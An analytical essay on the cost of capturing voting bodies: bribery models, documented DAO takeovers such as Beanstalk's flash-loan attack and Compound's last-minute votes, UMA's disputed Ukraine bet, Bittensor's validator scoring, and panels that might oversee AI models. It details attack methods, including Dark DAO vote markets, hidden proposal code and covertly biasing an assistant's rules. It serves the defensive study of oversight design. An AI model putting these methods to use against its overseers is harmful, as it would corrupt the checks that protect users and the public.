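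Suppose 100 jurors vote on whether a claim is true, and each earns $10 for siding with the majority. The claim is false, but a briber wants the verdict "true". The briber promises each juror who votes "true" $10.01 if the majority votes "false", and nothing if the majority votes "true".

| | Majority votes "false" | Majority votes "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes "false" | $10 | $0 |
| Juror votes "true" | $10.01 | $10 |

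Voting "true" pays a juror more, whatever they expect the others to do, because the briber will pay them if the attack fails. The majority therefore votes "true", the mechanism pays the jurors their $10, and the briber pays nothing. If the attack failed, at most 49 jurors could claim the bribe, so the briber needs to credibly promise about $500.

On a blockchain, a program can hold the bribe and pay it out automatically, which removes most of the doubt about whether the briber will pay. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working programs that bribe Ethereum's validators, the participants who put up deposits and vote on which blocks to accept. One program buys votes for a competing version of the record, another pays validators to leave, and a third buys influence over the network's random numbers. The briber's best offer to each validator for leaving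 is about $34,000.

Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, distinguish bribes for following instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. Miller's attack does the reverse of the second type and pays only if it fails, so its expected cost is the chance of failure multiplied by the bribes owed in that case. With a 20% chance of failure and 49 claimants, that is about $98.

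In theory, the jurors could split their votes to take the briber's money and still return the right verdict. If 51 voted "false" and 49 voted "true", the honest side would win and the group would collect every available reward and bribe. But each of the 51 would earn a cent more by switching, and if a few did, the briber would win without paying anything. Buterin considers several such schemes and doubts that they are stable. Larger deposits only increase the sum the briber must be able to promise.

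A rival briber is a more serious obstacle. The forum post *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* considers someone who would be harmed by the false verdict and makes jurors the opposite promise. Whoever wins this contest pays nothing, while the loser gets the verdict they opposed and may owe bribes to almost half the jurors. Raising the offer makes losing more expensive, and neither side can withdraw cheaply. An attacker who doesn't know who else has a stake in the verdict, or how much money they have, takes a real risk. A reply to the post cites a corporate takeover battle, *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, as a case where both sides made offers of this kind to shareholders.

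Some jurors will also vote honestly out of principle, or because they never hear of the bribe. Buterin notes that Bitcoin has survived despite the same weakness, since its miners earn their reward only if their block is in the chain that others accept. He suggests that there may be enough altruism to keep attackers unsure of success. A new panel of paid AI evaluators has no such record of survival, and if the evaluators are programs that maximise reward, they may have no altruism at all.

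### When a bribe can cost nothing

Dal Bó's committee and Buterin's jury are both cases of a general result. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, ask what an outsider must actually pay to bring about a chosen outcome by promising money, without changing the rules or forcing anyone. They assume that the outsider can see what everybody does, that people trust the promises, and that nobody picks an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. For a given pattern of votes, the cost is:

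C = the sum, over all voters, of the most each could gain by being the only one to deviate

| Voting pattern | Gain from deviating alone | C |
|---|---|---|
| Nine yes votes, five needed | None, since the measure passes anyway | $0 |
| Five yes votes, five needed | $100,000 for each yes voter | $500,000 |
| Nine yes votes, nine needed | $100,000 for each voter | $900,000 |
| 100 jurors all vote "true" | None, since a lone dissenter loses $10 | $0 |

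These figures leave out the token payments of a dollar or a cent. The cost is zero exactly when the pattern is already an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The outsider then needs to promise payment only for cases that never arise. Monderer and Tennenholtz also give a harmless use, in which promises keep two users from overloading the same server.

A simple check for designers is to ask whether any member of a body would do better by dissenting if every member voted for the wrong answer. In a majority vote whose members care only about the result, nobody would. Rewards for agreement make matters worse, because a dissenter loses money. A member who expects a reward for being proved right later, or who feels bound to vote honestly, does gain by dissenting, and the briber has to match that gain.

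Monderer and Tennenholtz show that an outsider who doesn't know what the players want cannot generally control them at zero cost. But this gives committees little protection. Dal Bó finds that his main results still hold when members' losses are private, and a briber can always promise more than any member could plausibly lose, because the promise goes unpaid.

### A defender who can answer

The models so far mostly give the briber no opponent. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) adds one, and gives the losing side a last chance to bribe members of the winner's majority. Suppose the nine members don't care about the measure and sell their votes to the higher bidder. The attacker makes offers first, and then a defender who would pay up to W to stop the measure makes counteroffers.

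If the attacker buys five members, the defender has to win back only one. The attacker must therefore pay every one of the five at least W, or the defender will buy the cheapest. With six members bought, the defender needs two of them, so W/2 each is enough. In general, an attacker who buys k members forces the defender to win back k − 4, which gives:

C = k × W / (k − 4)

| Members bought | Members the defender must win back | Payment to each | C |
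|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | W | 5W |
| 6 | 2 | W/2 | 3W |
| 7 | 3 | W/3 | 2.33W |
| 8 | 4 | W/4 | 2W |
| 9 | 5 | W/5 | 1.8W |

Bribing every member is cheapest, at 1.8W. The payments have to be equal because the defender would target any member who had received less. In larger committees the cost rises towards 2W.

An active defender therefore sets a minimum for C, even if the members would otherwise sell their votes for less. If a rival company would spend $10 million to block an approval, capturing the panel costs $18 million. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012) explain in *Sequential legislative lobbying* that the first buyer bids only if the offer will deter any credible reply. A defender with enough money may never have to spend it.

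W is what somebody is able and willing to spend, which can be far less than the harm. The release of a dangerous model might threaten millions of people, but if none of them would pay to defend the panel, W would be close to zero. The defender also has to learn of the attack in time. Dal Bó argues that even a tiny cost of entering the contest can keep a second briber out. Bribing an expert panel is also illegal for the defender, while defenders of a DAO have lawful options, such as buying tokens or campaigning among holders.

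The minimum cost of capture also depends on whether the defender can respond to the attacker's bids. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) considers three nearly neutral legislators and a defender who would pay at most 2 units. If the defender can respond, the attacker should spend 5 units. If both sides bid at once, the attacker should spend an average of 2.25 units, less than half as much, and still win at least 96% of the time.

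In their experiment, 162 students played the two buyers while a computer voted for the legislators. As the theory predicts, the attackers bought more votes than a bare majority, and they mostly bought fewer when the legislators leaned against them, but the exact numbers and amounts often differed from the predictions. When winning was expensive but still profitable, about a third of the attackers in the seven-legislator version made no offer at all. Real attackers may likewise be deterred even when C is somewhat below V, which would give a mechanism a little more protection than the calculation implies.

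When legislators lean against the measure, the attacker must also pay to overcome each one's resistance, so buying everyone may cost too much to be the best plan. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, works out when it is cheapest to buy a bare majority and when it is cheapest to buy everyone, and corrects one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions.

### Why small holders sell cheaply

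Token voting often spreads votes among thousands of people, which might seem to make it harder to corrupt. Buterin has argued that it can do the opposite, as Feichtinger and colleagues, in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, report. A small holder has little to lose from a successful attack and little influence over the vote, so it can be rational to sell for very little. The lowest price such a holder would accept is:

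price = chance of being pivotal × the holder's share of the harm

Suppose a captured vote would destroy $100 million of value, shared equally among the holders, and that each holder expects the others to be equally likely to vote either way. With ten holders, each stands to lose $10 million and has about a 25% chance of being pivotal. The price per vote is about $2.5 million, and the six votes needed cost roughly $15 million. With 10,000 holders, each stands to lose $10,000 and has about a 0.8% chance of being pivotal. The price per vote falls to about $80, and the 5,001 votes needed cost about $400,000.

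Under these assumptions, C falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of holders. But few votes are that evenly balanced. If the chance of being pivotal were one in 100,000, each holder would sell for ten cents, and a majority would cost about $500. Expectations can also reinforce themselves, since holders who think others are selling have even less reason to refuse.

The same logic applies to Bitcoin's miners. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman shows that an attacker can arrange the attack so that each miner's choice barely affects its chance of success, while other people bear most of the damage. The bribes can therefore be much smaller than the loss the miners would expect from a successful attack.

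Concentrated voting power is also dangerous, because an attacker may need to persuade only a few people. Delegates are especially attractive targets because they can control many votes without owning the tokens, so a fall in the token price may cost them nothing. Feichtinger and colleagues note that most delegates are publicly known, at least by a pseudonym, and would risk their reputation, future earnings and perhaps prosecution by taking a bribe. The size of the bribe a delegate would accept therefore depends mainly on the chance of exposure.

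Holders' moral reluctance to sell their votes raises C most when there are many holders. If each of the 5,001 sellers wanted an extra $100 for doing something they thought wrong, C would rise by about $500,000, which is more than everything else in the example. An attacker also has to reach thousands of people without alerting a large holder or another defender. Vote markets run by software make that easier. Repeated votes would let holders learn how much they had lost by selling cheaply, though perhaps too late.

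### Secret ballots and hidden vote buying

A briber who pays for yes votes has to know who voted yes. A secret ballot lets a member take the money, vote no and deny it. The briber can still promise selected members a sum if the measure passes, but cannot single out pivotal votes. In Dal Bó's model, five members of the nine-member committee then each need full compensation, so secrecy alone raises the cost of capture, C, from $9 back to about $500,000.

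Publishing the vote count can help a briber even when individual votes are secret. Dal Bó shows that in committees of more than three, a briber who sees only the totals can, at almost no cost, design public offers that make a unanimous yes vote the only equilibrium in which nobody votes at random. The offers are complicated, and they fail if members do randomise. Even so, a panel that worries about bribery could announce only the decision. If a jury pays its members for agreement, anyone who can see which jurors collected the reward can also work out how they voted.

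Secrecy also prevents the public from holding individual members to account. Dal Bó compares the two systems for three members who could lose their posts over a bad decision. Under secrecy the public replaces all three, and under open voting it replaces only those who voted yes. If a member would lose $100,000 from the measure and the post is worth $50,000, capture costs $300,000 under secrecy and $150,000 under open voting. If the post is worth $300,000, capture costs $800,000 either way, and open voting has the advantage of removing the corrupt members and keeping the honest ones. Dal Bó concludes that votes should stay secret unless individual accountability is strong and the public can recognise a bad vote.

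A secret ballot protects against vote buying only if voters cannot prove how they voted, even when they want to. A voter who can photograph a completed ballot can sell their vote by showing the buyer the photo. Votes on a blockchain are usually public, but so are the programs that buy them, so other participants may notice the buying and respond. Philip Daian and co-authors proposed the Dark DAO, a vote-buying program that hides who is buying, who is selling and how many votes have been bought.

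In any hidden market, the seller might cheat. A Dark DAO can prevent this with secure hardware, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The seller puts the secret key that authorises their votes under the control of a program inside the chip. The chip produces a cryptographic proof of which program it is running, so the buyer can check that the program will cast the vote as agreed and release payment only after doing so. If the key has never existed outside the chip, the seller has no other way to vote. This also defeats many secret electronic ballots, because the buyer controls the vote before anyone casts it and doesn't need to see it afterwards.

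Such a market would let strangers trade votes without doubting each other, and a defender would have nothing to respond to until the result came in. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active Dark DAO when they wrote in 2024, though researchers had published working prototypes. The method requires that votes are cast with a cryptographic key and that both sides trust the hardware. It would not work on reviewers who vote in person, on paper and behind a privacy screen, because they have no key to hand over.

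## Token and stake voting, and what documented takeovers cost

Half of the known attacks and similar incidents at DAOs involved somebody who bought, borrowed or already held a large number of tokens, while only one in seven involved bribery. The fullest public record is the one that Feichtinger and colleagues compiled at ETH Zurich. They searched papers, audits, news reports, blog posts and tweets, asked experts, and found 28 incidents on four blockchains between 2016 and 2024. They then sorted the methods into four groups:

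| Method | Incidents that used it |
|---|---|
| Buying, borrowing or already holding enough tokens | 14 |
| Exploiting voters' habits or the websites they vote through | 9 |
| Exploiting flaws in the code | 9 |
| Bribery | 4 |

Eight incidents combined methods, so the groups add up to more than 28.

The count probably understates bribery. Anyone can see an emptied treasury on the blockchain, but researchers can't find a bribe that a delegate takes and keeps quiet about. Some of the 28 incidents also had no attacker. For more than three months in 2021, a bug in Tally, a website for casting votes, turned votes against proposals into votes in favour. The exchange Binance once activated the voting rights of Uniswap tokens it held for customers, and said this was an accident. Dividing the number of successful attacks by 28 would therefore not give a success rate.

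In September 2021, somebody openly tried to bribe voters at Venus, a lending service. The proposal would have given a new group called "Team Bravo" control over votes and money, and it promised supporters $29 million in governance tokens. It passed, but the developers cancelled it. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that an attacker can pay bribes out of the proceeds. An attacker who does this needs hardly any money to begin with, and the attacker and the bribed voters resemble a majority that votes to share out the treasury.

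Renting votes is also cheap in theory, but a low rent reduces the cost of capture, C, only if enough votes are on offer at that price. Paladin Lending, a blockchain service, lets holders deposit their tokens in a pool and lets others pay a fee to vote with them. The renter never receives the tokens, so needs no collateral. When Feichtinger and colleagues looked at the pools in 2024, they found almost nothing to rent.

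### How many tokens an attacker needs

An attacker has to outvote only the people who take part, and few do. In the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured in March 2024, an average of 5% of all tokens were used in votes. Many DAOs also count only tokens that holders have delegated, to themselves or someone else, before voting starts. An attacker who delegates a large holding at the last moment can leave other holders no time to respond. In six of the DAOs, at least one address held more tokens than all those delegated, and could have taken over in this way without buying more tokens.

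Small holdings have been enough to take over small DAOs. In September 2021, an attacker bought 4% of Yuan Finance's tokens and passed a proposal that gave them control of the organisation. They created an almost unlimited number of new tokens and exchanged them for about $282,000 in other currencies. At Build Finance, members defeated an attacker's similar proposal in February 2022 after a warning in their chat group. The attacker moved the tokens to another wallet and tried again the next day. Nobody noticed the second proposal, and the attacker took $470,000.

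Synthetify's DAO had been inactive for months when an attacker targeted it in 2023. To test whether members were paying attention, the attacker made more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months, and nobody else voted on them. The attacker then hid code for withdrawing the DAO's funds in another proposal, which passed without opposition.

The records don't say what these attackers paid for their tokens. For Yam Finance, though, there is a price to work with. In July 2022 its tokens traded at $0.11, although each token's share of the treasury was worth $0.25. Suppose an attacker had bought just over half the tokens at that price, taken the whole treasury, and found the tokens worthless afterwards:

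C / V = (0.5 × $0.11) / $0.25 = 0.22

A purchase that large would have pushed the price up, but the attack would have been profitable even if the average price had quadrupled. Someone tried to take the treasury that month, when it was worth $3.1 million, by submitting a proposal with a false description. The team behind Yam cancelled the proposal.

### Steem and Indexed Finance

Token holders elect the 20 "witnesses" who run Steem, the blockchain behind the social network Steemit. In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, acquired 30% of the tokens, and the witnesses froze his tokens. Each side then tried to install its own witnesses, and Sun eventually won control.

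The capture ratio for Steem is unknown, because Feichtinger and colleagues give no price for the 30% and Sun was seeking control of a network, which has no obvious dollar value. Unlike a thief, he also had a reason to protect the value of his tokens. The freeze exposed him to a loss that their market price would not have included, since the people he wanted to replace could stop him from using what he had bought.

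The two attacks on Indexed Finance in November 2023 were plain attempts at theft. The project managed investment portfolios, and interest in it had declined after a hack two years earlier, but its DAO still controlled a store of assorted tokens. On 16 November, an attacker spent ten hours buying governance tokens, proposed taking control of the store, voted for the proposal, and sold the tokens. Selling early meant the attacker didn't have to hold the tokens through the whole vote, but it also took the attacker's holding below the minimum for a proposal, so anyone could have cancelled it. Nobody did, but members narrowly voted it down after one of the founders called on them to oppose it.

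Members then proposed locking the store forever so that no attacker could empty it. A day later, on 22 November, a second attacker with more tokens than the first proposed taking control. The members didn't have enough votes to defeat this proposal. But the members' own proposal was a day older and would take effect first, and the attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on it.

Neither side wanted the assets locked away for good. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The attacker is not known to have gained anything else, though the store must have looked more valuable when they decided to attack. Their loss on the tokens is unknown.

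Both attacks nearly succeeded, even though the DAO still had active members and a founder who raised the alarm. The members' best defence was a credible threat to destroy what the attackers were trying to capture, reducing the value controlled, V, to zero for everyone.

### Beanstalk and the billion-dollar loan

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value. On 17 April 2022, an attacker took over its governance with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is undone, so the lender doesn't ask for collateral.

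The attacker borrowed about $1 billion and used it to obtain two thirds of the votes. Beanstalk's emergency rule let a majority of that size carry out a proposal immediately. The attacker had described the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, but it transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. The attack caused about $182 million in losses, and the attacker kept about $76 million of that as profit.

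Comparing the size of the loan with the damage gives a very misleading ratio:

$1 billion / $182 million = 5.5

By that calculation, Beanstalk was safe. But the attacker got the $1 billion back within the same transaction, so the cost of capture was only the fee for the loan and the transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues don't report the fee. If it was 0.1% of the loan, the attacker paid $1 million to gain $77 million before costs:

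C / V = $1 million / $77 million = 0.013

The exact fee hardly matters, because the attacker made a $76 million profit. To make the attack unprofitable, the lender would have had to charge another 7.6% of a loan that lasted seconds. Beanstalk and its users lost a further $106 million that brought the attacker no profit. If V is the total harm, the ratio falls to about 0.005.

Beanstalk's designers could have known about this method. In October 2020, a project called BProtocol had used a flash loan at MakerDAO, another stablecoin organisation, to speed up approval of its own proposal. It borrowed Ethereum's currency, deposited that as collateral for a loan of MakerDAO's voting tokens, and voted with them. MakerDAO then added safeguards. Flash loans can't be used to sway a vote if a DAO leaves a delay between a proposal and the vote, because the borrower has to return the money before voting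 begins.

Ordinary loans can last long enough for the borrower to vote with the tokens, but they also give other people time to notice. In early 2022, someone borrowed a large number of MakerDAO's voting tokens, apparently to sway a vote. After members found out, the borrower returned the tokens without voting.

### Compound and the last 34 minutes

Pahari and colleagues traced the attack on Compound, a large lending service, to 29 wallets, which obtained 563,790 tokens through four exchanges over the four months before the vote in July 2024. The group borrowed another 118,089 tokens from Compound itself. Members on Compound's forum suspected that the group held about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true number.

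The group made three proposals. The first two failed, and each proposal drew fewer opposing votes than the one before it, probably because people expected it to fail as well. On the third, the group held back most of its votes until shortly before the deadline. Of the 682,191 votes in favour, 563,591 arrived in the last 34 minutes, the final ones with eight minutes left. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

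The group's tokens add up to 681,879, almost exactly the number of votes in favour, so hardly anybody else can have supported the proposal. Without the tokens it borrowed from Compound's own lending business, the group would have lost by at least 68,000 votes.

Pahari and colleagues give neither the price of the tokens nor the value of the prize, so the ratio of cost to value is unknown. The slow purchase may still have cost little. At 5% annual interest, holding the tokens for four months costs at most 1.7% of the purchase price in interest, and the attackers could hope to resell them.

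The attack also shows how hard it is to judge from public data whether enough tokens are for sale. In March 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues measured the tokens available on two versions of Uniswap, a blockchain-based exchange. For Compound, these were about 15% of the average number of votes cast, which suggests that nobody could quickly have bought a majority there. Their figure left out exchanges run by companies, whose stocks of tokens are hard to measure, and the attackers used exchanges of this kind.

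Compound's members later gave a trusted party the power to veto proposals. The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | What the attacker used | Value at stake | Result | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steem, 2020 | 30% of the tokens, price unknown | Control of the network | Attacker won | Unknown |
| Yuan Finance, 2021 | 4% of the tokens, price unknown | About $282,000 taken | Attacker won | Unknown |
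| Build Finance, 2022 | Tokens, price unknown | $470,000 taken | Attacker won on the second attempt | Unknown |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | A loan of about $1 billion, fee unknown | About $76 million in profit, $182 million in damage | Attacker won | About 0.013 if the fee was 0.1% |
| Indexed Finance, 2023, first attack | Tokens, price unknown | The DAO's remaining assets, value unknown | Members narrowly won | Unknown |
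| Indexed Finance, 2023, second attack | Tokens, price unknown | The same assets; the attacker received about $10,000 | Attacker withdrew | Unknown |
| Compound, 2024 | 563,790 tokens obtained through exchanges and 118,089 borrowed, cost unknown | Unknown | Attackers won the vote | Unknown |

The right-hand column is nearly empty because the attacker's losses are much harder to determine than the damage. To calculate C, researchers would need to know what the attacker paid, what the tokens sold for afterwards, and whether the attacker had also bet on a fall in their price. Attackers spread their purchases over many wallets and private exchanges, which makes all of this hard to trace.

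### The Ukraine bet on Polymarket

Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events by buying shares that pay $1 if the prediction is right. UMA's token holders vote on disputed results. People had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. In March, UMA's voters settled the bet as "yes", although no agreement existed and Polymarket had published a clarification that it was too early to settle.

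Suspicion fell on a wallet called BornTooLate.Eth, which voted "yes" with about 1.3 million UMA tokens. Cryptonewz's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), a copy of CoinDesk's original report, reports that those tokens cost over $2 million. The owner had begun buying them more than a year earlier. The largest winner on the bet made just over $55,000, and the largest loser lost about $73,000.

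Dividing the price of the tokens by the largest win gives a ratio of about 36, which makes the vote look like a terrible investment. But the wallet still held the tokens when the report appeared. If the owner had also been the largest winner, and had lost only a week's interest at 5% a year, the calculation would be:

C = $2 million × 0.05 × 7/365 = about $1,900

C / V = $1,900 / $55,000 = 0.035

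A 2.75% fall in the price of UMA's tokens would have cost the owner the $55,000, so the ratio depends almost entirely on how far people expected a wrong verdict to lower the token's price. The owner could also use the tokens again in later disputes, which would lower the cost per vote.

The report doesn't say that the voter and the winner were the same person, and the voter may have had no bet at all. A Polymarket user called Tenadome, quoted in Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet*, blamed negligence. According to Tenadome, the large UMA holders who vote in every dispute decided the outcome. Most of them are connected with UMA's team, and they do not trade on Polymarket. By this account, they ignored the clarification to collect their rewards and avoid penalties. If so, nobody captured the vote, because no outsider set out to change the result.

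Polymarket refused to pay refunds. It conceded that the result went against its own clarification but said that this "wasn't a market failure", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. CoinDesk's follow-up, *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025), described the manipulation as suspected and noted that Polymarket had defended UMA's voting process.

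Tenadome's explanation fits UMA's incentives. UMA penalises voters for wrong answers, but the vote decides which answer is right, so a voter who expects the majority to be wrong does better by joining it. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) suggests that voters may be afraid to tell the truth once large holders have visibly backed a false answer. In October 2025, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result. If holdings were similar in March, BornTooLate.Eth could not have reached that threshold alone, though a wallet of that size may not need to if other voters follow it.

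Later disputes have been just as hard to classify, because a bought vote can look the same as an honest one when the question has no clear answer. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA's co-founder denied there was any evidence of manipulation after an argument over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit.

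### How UMA settles disputes in 2026

UMA's token holders still have the final say in the disputes that reach them, but most bets never reach them. Somebody proposes a result and backs it with a bond, typically $750. Others have between two hours and two days to challenge it by posting an equal bond, and the result stands if nobody does. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed results up to November 2025, or about 1%.

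On Polymarket's newer systems, a first dispute usually cancels the proposed result and starts a fresh round. A later dispute can send the question to UMA's token holders. They submit sealed votes and then reveal them, which takes two to four days in all.

Polymarket's administrators can also pause a question, reset it or, after a waiting period, settle it by hand. Nechepurenko found that they had seldom used such powers. UMA's current software can restrict who proposes a result to an approved list, but according to Polymarket's user guide, anybody may propose one. Nechepurenko does not resolve the contradiction, because neither document proves which rule applied to a particular bet. If a list does apply, whoever controls it is another possible target for an attacker.

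According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would always cost more than the attacker could gain, which means a capture ratio above 1 for every bet. The gain can be large because shares in the losing side become cheap once the true result is clear. An attacker who buys a million of them at two cents each pays $20,000 and receives $1 million if the vote declares that side the winner.

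Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, checked this condition against 3,029 Polymarket bets challenged before June 2026. They measured the attacker's possible gain as the total value of the shares outstanding at the time of the challenge, and the cost as the market value of 65% of the voters' tokens, the proportion needed to win. The possible gain exceeded the cost in 24 cases, or 0.8%.

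Their figure for the gain is probably too high, since an attacker would have to find owners willing to sell all those shares. Their figure for the cost is also too high for UMA as it works now, because it assumes the attacker loses every token. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, UMA has no independent procedure for punishing a majority that votes falsely. If the attacker could resell the tokens at a 10% loss, C would be only 6.5% of the value of the voters' tokens. Every bet with a possible gain above that would have a ratio below 1, and there may be many more than 24 such bets.

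UMA depends instead on the expectation that a corrupt verdict would lower its token's price. That deterrent is the same size whether the attacker stands to gain $10,000 or $10 million. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* warns that each successful attack may lower the token's price and so make the next attack cheaper.

### Token votes over AI

No leading AI company lets token holders decide how its models behave. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) reviewed attempts to give communities a say in AI alignment, the effort to make models act on human values and intentions. They concluded that such governance "has been explored but not put into practice".

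The experiments they review were mostly consultations. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved the AI company Anthropic, members of the public suggested principles for a model and voted on them. A model trained on the results showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's standard principles. OpenAI paid for similar experiments, including Inclusive.AI, which borrowed methods from DAOs and studied how token distribution and voting rules affected the results and people's sense of fairness.

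Allen and colleagues see little reason for AI companies to give up control of their models. They also point to the difficulty of combining the values of people who disagree, and to an "enforcement gap". A program can carry out the result of a vote in a DAO, but AI companies train their models on their own computers, where no blockchain program can make them follow one. A developer could be required to post a deposit that it would lose unless it proved it had trained the model as the voters decided, but the methods for proving this are far from ready for the most advanced models.

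Existing DAOs in AI mostly govern networks and money. Allen and colleagues name two projects, Modulus Labs and Giza, that are exploring DAOs for networks that run AI models, but voters there would also control technical settings, not the models themselves. An attacker who captured such a vote could gain money or influence over the network, but not direct control over what a model says.

### Bittensor, where stake directs the rewards

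Bittensor is closer to AI oversight because its validators' scores determine which AI developers get paid. An attacker would want to raise their own models' scores or lower a competitor's.

Token holders at Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, vote on which of its trading pools receive rewards. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a continuing contest, known as the Curve Wars, in which other projects openly pay holders to direct rewards to their pools. In November 2021 a project called Mochi Inu gained so much influence over the votes that an emergency committee cut off its rewards. Whoever controls the votes in such a system earns a steady income without needing to empty a treasury, and the voters can sell their support again at each vote.

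Because Bittensor uses the stake-weighted median of these scores, an attacker with more than half of a sub-network's stake can set any score they like. An attacker with less can still move the score if honest validators disagree. Suppose the honest scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, so that the honest median is 0.4. If an attacker with 30% of the stake gives the highest possible score, the median moves up to the point that 50/70, or about 71%, of the honest stake falls below:

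0.2 + (0.71 × 0.4) = about 0.49

If the honest validators had all given a score of 0.4, the same attacker would not have moved the median. Partial control therefore helps an attacker most where quality is a matter of opinion, as it often is with AI output.

The capture ratio for a sub-network depends on the value of its stake and on the rewards it pays out. Suppose the stake is worth $20 million and the network pays model developers $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. An attacker buys $10 million of the stake, holds it for a year at 5% interest, and resells it at a 10% loss. If the attacker's models collect half the rewards, then:

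C = $500,000 + $1 million = $1.5 million

V = $7.3 million / 2 = $3.65 million

C / V = 0.41

These numbers are invented, and Bittensor's real ratio is unknown. If the network also pays validators for scoring, the attacker would earn back some of the cost, but the purchase might push the price up enough to make the attack unprofitable.

Lui and Sun's measurements of concentration show how few people an attacker would have to win over in many sub-networks, but not how much each would charge. Someone who already held a majority would not have to buy anything, and would risk only a fall in the value of their own stake. Lui and Sun's data also predate the protocol change of February 2025. Estimating the cost of capture in 2026 would require the current stake and rewards of each sub-network, and the number of tokens someone could buy without moving the price.

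### When a vote controls a model's behaviour

If token holders did control how a model behaved, the size of their treasury would be a poor measure of V. Suppose a DAO has $500,000 in its treasury and sets the rules for an AI assistant with 10 million users. Capturing it costs $2 million. If V counts only the treasury, the ratio is 4, which looks safe. But a company might pay for a rule that made the assistant favour its products. If the rule earned the company ten cents per user each month and went unnoticed for a year, V would be $12 million and the ratio would be 0.17. A government that wanted the assistant to avoid certain subjects might pay more than that, and there would be no market price from which to estimate how much.

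C could also be lower. A thief who empties a treasury usually ruins the token, and so loses money on the tokens used to win the vote. But a small change in a model's answers might not affect the token's price. An attacker with $20 million in tokens would lose $10 million if the price fell by half, but only $200,000 if it fell by 1%. An attacker who wants lasting influence therefore has an incentive to choose changes that nobody notices.

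The token holders would also have less reason to refuse a bribe, since the price of a vote depends on the holder's own share of the harm. In the earlier example, 10,000 holders shared $100 million of damage, and a majority cost about $400,000. If 99% of the damage fell on the model's users and other outsiders, the same votes would cost about $4,000. Giving users votes could partly correct this. Allen and colleagues list users, technical contributors, safety researchers, investors and affected communities among those who might deserve a say, but they treat how to divide power among them as an unsolved problem.

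Voters would also find it harder to understand what they were approving. Even in ordinary DAOs, a proposal's description may not match its effect. In May 2023, an attacker targeting Tornado Cash, a service for making cryptocurrency payments private, copied a proposal that members had previously accepted and added a hidden function. After members approved the copy, the attacker used that function to replace the proposal's code and withdraw tokens. A programmer who read the code closely could have found the trick. Voters approving training data for a model might have no comparable way to check, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading the data.

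The developer would still have to carry out the result of a token vote. If it can ignore votes, it can refuse to act on a corrupt one, which makes the vote less valuable to an attacker. But the developer's managers then make the final decision, and an attacker could try to influence them directly without buying any tokens.

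## Panels of human reviewers

To capture a panel of named experts, an attacker has to bribe the members, influence who becomes a member, or control what the members earn, because the panel has no tokens to buy.

Bribery is probably the most expensive of these, because an expert who takes a bribe risks a career. Suppose five of nine members must approve a deployment worth $10 million to a company. Each expects to earn another $3 million before retiring, and would lose all of it if a bribe became public, which has a 10% chance:

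C = 5 × 10% × $3 million = $1.5 million

The capture ratio is 0.15, so the bribes are still profitable. The chance of exposure would have to reach about 67% to raise the ratio to 1. Promising money only for pivotal votes wouldn't remove this cost, since a member who accepts such an offer risks exposure even if the money never arrives. A legal favour, such as a well-paid job a year later, avoids most of the cost.

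### Buying a seat

An attacker who can fill a panel with friendly members doesn't need to bribe it. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has several panels that its token holders elect. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, a user called hitmonlee.eth paid 5 ETH (Ethereum's currency), or about $10,000, in April 2025 to use 19.3 million votes in the election for the Oversight and Transparency Committee. The buyer backed Joseph Schiarizzi. The tokens behind those votes were worth over $6.5 million, so the rent was about 0.15% of their value.

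The seller was LobbyFi, a marketplace for votes. Colebrander and Nave describe how it works in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*. Token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi in return for income and can withdraw them at any time. LobbyFi sells the votes as a single block, either at a fixed price or in an auction between the two sides of a proposal. If an auction doesn't reach the minimum price, LobbyFi abstains.

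LobbyFi's team told Colebrander and Nave that, when a proposal has an identifiable beneficiary, they generally charge 1% of the expected financial gain. If the block of votes being sold decided the outcome, this policy alone would set the capture ratio at 0.01. An overseer wants the price to be too high for buyers to accept, but a seller of votes wants a price they will accept.

The April sale cost rather more than 1%. CryptoSlate put the pay for the committee seat at about 66 ETH over a year, including a possible bonus:

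C / V = 5 ETH / 66 ETH = 0.076

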